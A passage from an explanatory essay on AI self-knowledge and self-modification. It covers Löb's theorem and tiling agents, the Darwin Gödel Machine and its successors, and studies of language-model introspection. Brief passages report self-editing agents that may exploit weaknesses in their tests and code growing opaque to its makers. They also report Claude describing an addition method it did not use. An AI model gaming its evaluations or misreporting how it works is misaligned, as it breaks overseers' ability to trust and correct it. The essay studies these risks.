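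Most code was not designed to resist analysis in this way. Grouping states works well when many of them behave alike, as with the seL4 kernel's invariants. It works much less well when each combination of features has its own rule.

### A program that contains its own text

According to an old saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. This seems to rely on the idea that a mind has to be larger than anything it can represent in full, so that nothing could ever represent itself. Here is a counterexample in the language Python:

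```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, in which `%r` marks the place for a quoted text, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The second line inserts a quoted copy of the template at `%r` and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. Like the English instruction to print a text twice, the program stores only one part of itself and computes the rest.

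Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can do this whatever else they do. His recursion theorem can be stated in this way: for any program F that takes a program's text and some data *x*, there is a program P such that

P(*x*) = F(text of P, *x*) for every *x*.

So P does whatever F would do if given P's text. F could count the lines, look for loops without limits, or search for proofs about the text. The method in the Python example makes a 1,000-line program about twice as long, because the program also has to contain those lines as data. `contrary` relies on the same theorem, since it has to pass its own text to the checker.

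The Python program can print its text but cannot answer any question about it, so having the text is not the same as understanding it. But F can be as good an analyser as anyone can build. If F can prove that programs of a certain kind never write outside their memory, and P is of that kind, then P can use F to prove this about itself. The saying may still be true of human brains, which nobody designed to be readable, but it doesn't hold for all minds or programs.

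### Doing the opposite of a prediction

A program that has its own text can still fail to predict itself. Consider this one:

```
program defiant:
    guess = predict(own text)
    if guess is "red": print "blue"
    else:              print "red"
```

Whatever method `predict` uses, it either never finishes or gets the answer wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Hamkins and Nenu quote, connects the halting theorem with an old argument against perfect introspection, that if you could work out what you would do ten seconds from now, you could then do something else. They also quote Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote that fully fathoming oneself leads to paradoxes and that this is the crux of Turing's work on halting. His claim goes further than the proof, which shows only that a program cannot always have a correct prediction of its own behaviour in time to act against it. A program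 that prints "red" whatever it predicts can still predict its output correctly.

Someone else, such as one of its builders, can predict `defiant` by running a copy on another computer and watching what it prints. But the prediction fails if they tell the program before it acts and it uses their prediction as its guess. If a computer can carry out their method of prediction, somebody could also put that method inside `defiant`. The paradox depends on whether the program reacts to the prediction, not on whether the prediction came from the program or from a person.

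A program cannot predict its whole run by simulating it step by step in advance. If the run takes T steps, including the simulation, then simulating it takes at least T steps, and starting the simulation takes at least one more. T would have to be at least T + 1, so the simulation can never finish. Simulating only the next hour does not help either, because on the same machine the simulation takes at least an hour.

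To save time, the program needs a shortcut. If it is about to add the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, it can use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 to calculate the total, 500,000,500,000, at once. It could also send a copy of itself to a faster machine, but its builders could do the same.

### What a proof system cannot prove about itself

Other limits concern proofs about proofs. Let S be a formal system that includes the usual axioms for whole numbers. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a program can list. "S ⊢ A" means S proves the statement A, and □A is the statement, written in the language of S, that S proves A. S is consistent if it does not prove a falsehood such as 0 = 1.

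- Gödel's second theorem: if S is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. In symbols, S ⊬ ¬□(0 = 1).
- Löb's theorem: if S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true", then S can already prove A. In symbols, if S ⊢ □A → A, then S ⊢ A.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as the Python program. Assume S proves □A → A, and construct a sentence L equivalent to "if S proves L, then A".

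1. If S proves L, it also proves □L → A, because that is what L amounts to.
2. If S proves L, it also proves □L, because S can confirm a proof by checking its steps.
3. Together these give a proof of A. S can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □A.
4. By assumption, S proves □A → A, so it proves □L → A.
5. That is L itself. So S has proved L, and by checking that proof it also proves □L.
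6. Steps 4 and 5 give A.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is 0 = 1. In that case, □A → A means that S never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that S is consistent. If S could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

This gives an example of a program whose behaviour S cannot settle. The program goes through all possible proofs in S and stops if it finds one of 0 = 1. If S is consistent, the program runs forever, but S cannot prove that it will. A stronger system can prove it, but that system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

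Builders lose little in practice when a logic cannot prove its own consistency. The seL4 team had to assume that Isabelle's logic is consistent, but a proof of this within the same logic would not have reassured them much, because an inconsistent logic of this kind proves every statement, including its own consistency.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

Löb's theorem is more of an obstacle to a program that wants to replace itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied programs that approve the construction of other programs very like themselves. Suppose a parent program reasons in S and wants to build a successor that also reasons in S and performs an action *b* only after proving that *b* is safe. The parent knows this about the successor:

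if the successor does *b*, then □(*b* is safe).

Before it builds the successor, the parent has to prove this:

if the successor does *b*, then *b* is safe.

To get from "it is provable that *b* is safe" to "*b* is safe", the parent program needs □(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that *b* is safe. The parent would therefore have to work through its successor's possible actions in advance, but the reason for building a better successor is that it will find things its parent did not.

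A parent program can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system if the parent's axioms include the claim that everything the weaker system proves is true. That successor can approve one that is weaker still. A parent with ten such layers can approve ten generations, and the tenth cannot approve another. Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for programs with limited memory and time.

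*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine cannot conclude that A is true, even though it knows that the assistant reasons exactly as it does. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, as Rocq did with Claude's 180 million lines of proof. Löb's theorem therefore causes trouble when a program has to approve proofs that nobody has written yet or that are too long to write out, but it is no objection to relying on a proof that has already been checked.

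### Ways round the obstacle

Weaver shows that the simplest remedy, letting the machine act when it has proved A or has proved □A ("S proves A"), is not enough. The machine might prove "either A is true or S proves A", which ought to justify acting but is neither A nor □A. Or it might prove that S can prove A(*n*) for each number *n* separately, without being able to prove that A(*n*) holds for every *n*. This happens if A(*n*) is "*n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", because proving that for every *n* would prove that S is consistent.

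Weaver instead calls a statement "assertible" if there is a perfect justification for it. In his system, A implies that A is assertible, but the machine cannot infer A from the fact that A is assertible. The system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible, and Weaver shows that the system is consistent if all the axioms of S are true. The makers would have to decide for themselves that assertible statements are reliable enough, and program the machine to act on them.

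Other researchers restrict the environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes proof-based programs that can approve successors like themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their surroundings. Soares shows that one kind of mathematical model of cause and effect meets the conditions, but builders can't conclude from this that the real world does.

Giving up certainty may help more. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers programs that estimate quantities using arguments that later arguments can overturn. It suggests that such a program could plausibly trust its own future arguments, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches some results for programs that choose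 the option they expect to have the best outcome.

In the simplest of these results, a program that chooses its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on how it behaves. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one decision settles everything and no realistic program could plan that way. A program that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press either a red or a green button, twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, even though green twice would pay more. Demski and colleagues can prove that such a program has no reason to modify itself only by assuming that it never faces this kind of problem, an assumption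 they call "bold and unjustifiable".

Logics of knowledge and belief have similar problems. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves, because these logics contain the rules used in Löb's proof. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), questions whether programs should rely on proofs about their surroundings. He argues that such proofs depend on assumed probabilities and so are no more reliable than statistics, and that AI's recent successes have come from statistical learning instead of logic. This objection is good when the goal concerns the outside world, but weaker when a program replaces its sorting routine with a faster one, because proving that the two routines give the same results requires only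 a model of the machine.

### The same limits for people

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can escape these limits because they can see that a consistent system is consistent, although the system cannot prove it. But Gödel's theorem establishes only that if the system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, and the system can prove that conditional statement itself. People need some other way to know that the system is consistent. Builders who believe that the proof assistant Isabelle is consistent do so because experts have examined its logic and nobody has found a contradiction. A program could accept the same evidence, or take the system's consistency as an extra axiom, and would then be in the same position as the builders.

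The halting theorem also applies to people who follow any method a computer could carry out, and nobody has shown that programmers have a better method. Builders and programs can both prove facts about particular code, choose code that makes such proofs easier, and answer "unknown" when they fail. So these theorems cannot settle whether a program or its builders will know more about the program's code.

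## What self-inspecting systems have shown so far

Logic doesn't determine whether self-inspection will reveal more about a program's code than its builders know, so the answer depends on how real self-inspecting systems perform. The best-studied one is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It changes its own code and measures how well the new version performs, whereas the original Gödel machine had to prove that a change would help.

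### An agent that edits its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent, a simple Python program that gives a language model a programming task and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The machine then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be parents, but every agent has some chance.
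2. A language model reads the record of a task, usually one that the parent failed, and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and at least 50 more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

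The archive keeps weaker agents because their descendants may turn out better. Two edits in the best agent's ancestry lowered the score, but later edits raised it above its previous level.

The first agent solved 20 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test made from real problems in open-source software. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. These results used language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models score far higher.

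The edits were the kind a human programmer might suggest. The first agent could only replace whole files, but later ones could replace a few lines. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best. These changes helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the machine had not used while improving itself, the first agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5 percent.

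Zhang and colleagues gave up on proof because they thought it impossible in practice to prove that most changes would help. For example, a new testing tool that looks useful may lead the language model to make mistakes, so proving that the tool helps would require proving how the model will respond to it.

### Whether trial shows understanding

A higher score after an edit doesn't show that the editor knew why the edit would help. Suppose the editor is guessing, each edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score by five points, and the system always builds on its best agent so far. In 12 attempts, about six edits will help, so the score will rise by about 30 points.

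Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested whether the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that edits its own code, responds to the failures it is shown. The test borrows an idea from biology, where Luria and Delbrück had asked whether mutations respond to the conditions that select them. The machine chooses a failed task at random to guide each edit. If its edits respond to what went wrong, they should repair that task more often than the other tasks the parent version failed. In 145 edits, the machine repaired the chosen task 12 times (8.3 percent), while chance alone would have given about 16. The repair rate for the other failed tasks was 11.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points for the chosen task, but it could have missed a small one.

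This doesn't prove that the edits were blind. The machine was instructed to make general improvements, and an edit that removes a cause shared by every failure will repair each of them equally often. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same sensible proposal to let the agent change a range of lines.

Still, a typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Rong He simulated runs in which the edits did as much harm as good on average. The best simulated agent typically reached 51 percent, compared with 50 percent in the real run. The simulation used settings measured in the real runs, so it shows only that selection could have produced the gains without any insight from the editor.

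In a separate experiment, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The revisions fixed that question 52 percent of the time and the model's other failures 27 percent of the time, so the evidence did influence them. But the model's overall score fell by 19 points, mostly because it also rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of its answers, without seeing what else depended on that line.

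The same experiment included instructions with planted errors. One bad rule told the model to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In six of 12 cases, the model diagnosed a failure to follow the rule, when following the rule had caused the wrong answer. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem. The model did better with a rule about rounding, which it corrected in five of six cases. A larger model might have done better with both.

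### Systems that change how they improve

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes this line of work as a search through possible designs for the software around a language model. Most of the successors try to improve that search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that earlier systems based each edit on one agent's attempt at one task. Its method compares several agents' attempts at the same task. This seems a good response to Rong He's result, since a comparison can show which difference between the agents mattered.

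*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the system edit the procedure that proposes improvements. In the original system, people wrote that procedure and the system could not change it. The new agents added a memory and a record of their own performance. On a task of predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the score rose from 0 to 71 percent. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The original system scored 59 percent after people adapted it to the task by hand, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper says that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

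These systems also depend on their tests, just as a proof depends on its specification. An agent that edits itself to score well may exploit a weakness in the test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) therefore improves the evaluators along with the agents. It accepts a new evaluator only if the evaluator passes a check against independent correct answers, which somebody still has to supply.

Self-editing can also make a program harder for its makers to understand. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that repeated changes could produce increasingly complex logic that people cannot interpret. The developers recorded every change, but as with the bank's loan program, a person can understand each change without understanding how the changes work together.

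### Code that people can read and weights that nobody wrote

The Darwin Gödel Machine could inspect only part of itself. Its agents used a language model to read and change their own Python code. The model itself stayed the same, and the agents reached it through its developer's servers, without access to its weights.

The code that runs a language model can be just a few hundred lines long. It turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights in one layer after another, and uses the result to choose the next word or part of a word. The code can be this short because the layers mostly repeat the same operations with different weights. A good programmer could understand every line without knowing what the model can do, such as whether it can write French, because that depends on the weights.

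Meta's Llama 70B has about 70 billion weights, and it needs at least one multiplication for nearly every weight to produce a word. Someone with a pencil could in principle work out any reply, as with Turing's program on the Manchester computer, but at one multiplication a second, a single word would take nearly 10,000 years of full-time work. The finished calculation would give the model's output for one input without explaining why the model produced it.

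When the programmers who wrote an old payroll system leave, they take the reasons for its code with them. Nobody ever had such reasons for a model's weights. People chose the training data and the training method, and an automatic process adjusted the weights until the model made better predictions. The model could not have read about its finished weights during training either, because they did not exist yet.

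A language model's source code therefore reveals as little about its behaviour to the model as it does to the builders. If the model has better information about itself than they do, that information must come from elsewhere, possibly from detecting something about its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can know things about itself that another model can't learn from examples of its behaviour. For instance, they asked what the second letter of a model's answer would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would answer "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They trained Llama 70B to predict its own answers, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict Llama's answers from the same number of examples, and tested both on new kinds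 of prompts. Then they swapped the models' roles.

| What the models had to predict | The model itself | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own short answers better than the other model did, although GPT-4o was more capable. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's answers hardly improved its predictions of them. After the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent, although they had not trained it to predict the new behaviour.

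*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage may come from differences between the two models. For instance, models trained on different texts may favor different endings, and each would then guess its own more easily without examining itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model briefly simulates its answer and then picks out the letter. That would explain why the models failed with longer answers, such as when they had to name the main character of a story they would write, since the simulation would have to include much of the story. The result doesn't show that a model has information its builders can't get, because they can give it the prompt and read the answer.

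A model that can predict its own answer can't necessarily explain how it reaches it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum, and another calculated that the last digit was 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, who also often invent explanations for what they do.

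### Noticing an injected thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, compared what models reported about themselves with changes he had made inside them. In one case he recorded Claude's activations while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. He then added the difference to its activations in another conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude answered that it noticed something to do with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have given the idea away.

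When Lindsey injected an idea into Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at the best layer and strength, the models noticed and named it about 20 percent of the time. He writes that failures "remain the norm" and that the models may have made up other details in their reports.

Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on Claude because they have no access to its activations. They have tried similar ones on models with public weights, and the results vary widely. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Qwen-72B reached 88.6 percent accuracy in its best setting, which included a document about introspection, but such a document lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. If an ability depends this much on the wording of the prompt, builders can't rely on it to learn what a model is doing.

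Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what a correct answer shows. They added trials in which the prompt text pushed the model towards an idea, with no change to its activations. Four models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual, but not that their activations had been altered.

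Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers removed the connection between the labels and the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance.

Introspection has been compared with reflection, a feature of some programming languages. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A language model always uses its activations, but whether it also represents facts about them is an open question. Correct reports alone cannot settle it, because a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever one number exceeded a limit and be right every time without having any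 other information about itself.

Lindsey claims only a limited and unreliable ability, so these results challenge the interpretation of his experiment more than the experiment itself. Other studies suggest that the ability is narrow. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which injections made models more likely to answer yes, and another in which models could detect a disturbance but not reliably identify its content.

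### Claude's share in building its successors

Language models can help build their successors without this kind of self-knowledge. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, so they may share blind spots with the model they rate. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* mentions that it is also hard to get accurate estimates by surveying employees about this.

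Even if the figure is accurate, it measures work on AI systems, not Claude's knowledge of its own weights. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Claude can likewise write training code, run experiments and keep what works without knowing why its own weights produce its answers. The successor will also have different weights, so what Claude knew about its own might not apply.

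People still do much of the checking. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, published in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, Schlak (2026) reported that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI had improved small pieces of software, such as code that affects how fast a model trains. Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral dissertation was on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which code the AI should improve, and that the main gap is verification. Jeff Clune, who helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, gave self-improving AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and a 50 percent chance within five. Clune had a stake in the forecast because he had been working on self-improving AI at his own start-up since the beginning of 2026.

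According to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose review used to take 20 percent of the time, and AI makes everything else 100 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole process would be less than five times as fast as before. A company in this position has a strong reason to stop reviewing as soon as it trusts the model's judgment, so Anthropic's continued use of human review suggests that it does not yet trust Claude to check the code alone.

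### How these systems compare with their builders

A language model may have more information about a large program's code than any one of its builders, simply because it reads faster. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a little evidence that a program also has an advantage in editing itself. On SWE-bench, Rong He found that 49 percent of edits produced a working agent when each agent edited itself, compared with 33 percent when the first agent did all the editing. The first agent's success rate fell as its descendants changed, while the self-editing agents' rate rose. But the comparison was with an older version of the agent that used the same language model, not with a person who knew the code.

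It is harder to argue that a model can report more about itself than the whole team can find out, because the team can run copies of the model and measure its activations. Rubin and colleagues gave a model nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations for one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to answer the same question from the activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time and the model 11.1 percent, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent.

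The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model had none in its prompt. But builders can train probes, so the probe's advantage is real. The model also did far worse when the researchers disturbed a later layer, scoring only 37.7 percent. The probe scored 37.2 percent even on an untrained network with random weights. A disturbance apparently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that reports it correctly may be unable to report much else about its own workings. The gap narrowed a great deal during training, and a later model might close it on this task. That model would still have to close the gap on questions about ordinary reasoning, where nobody has planted the answer in advance.

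No existing system can give anything close to a complete account of how it works. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not correctly explain how it added two small numbers, and a complete account would have to cover every answer it could give.
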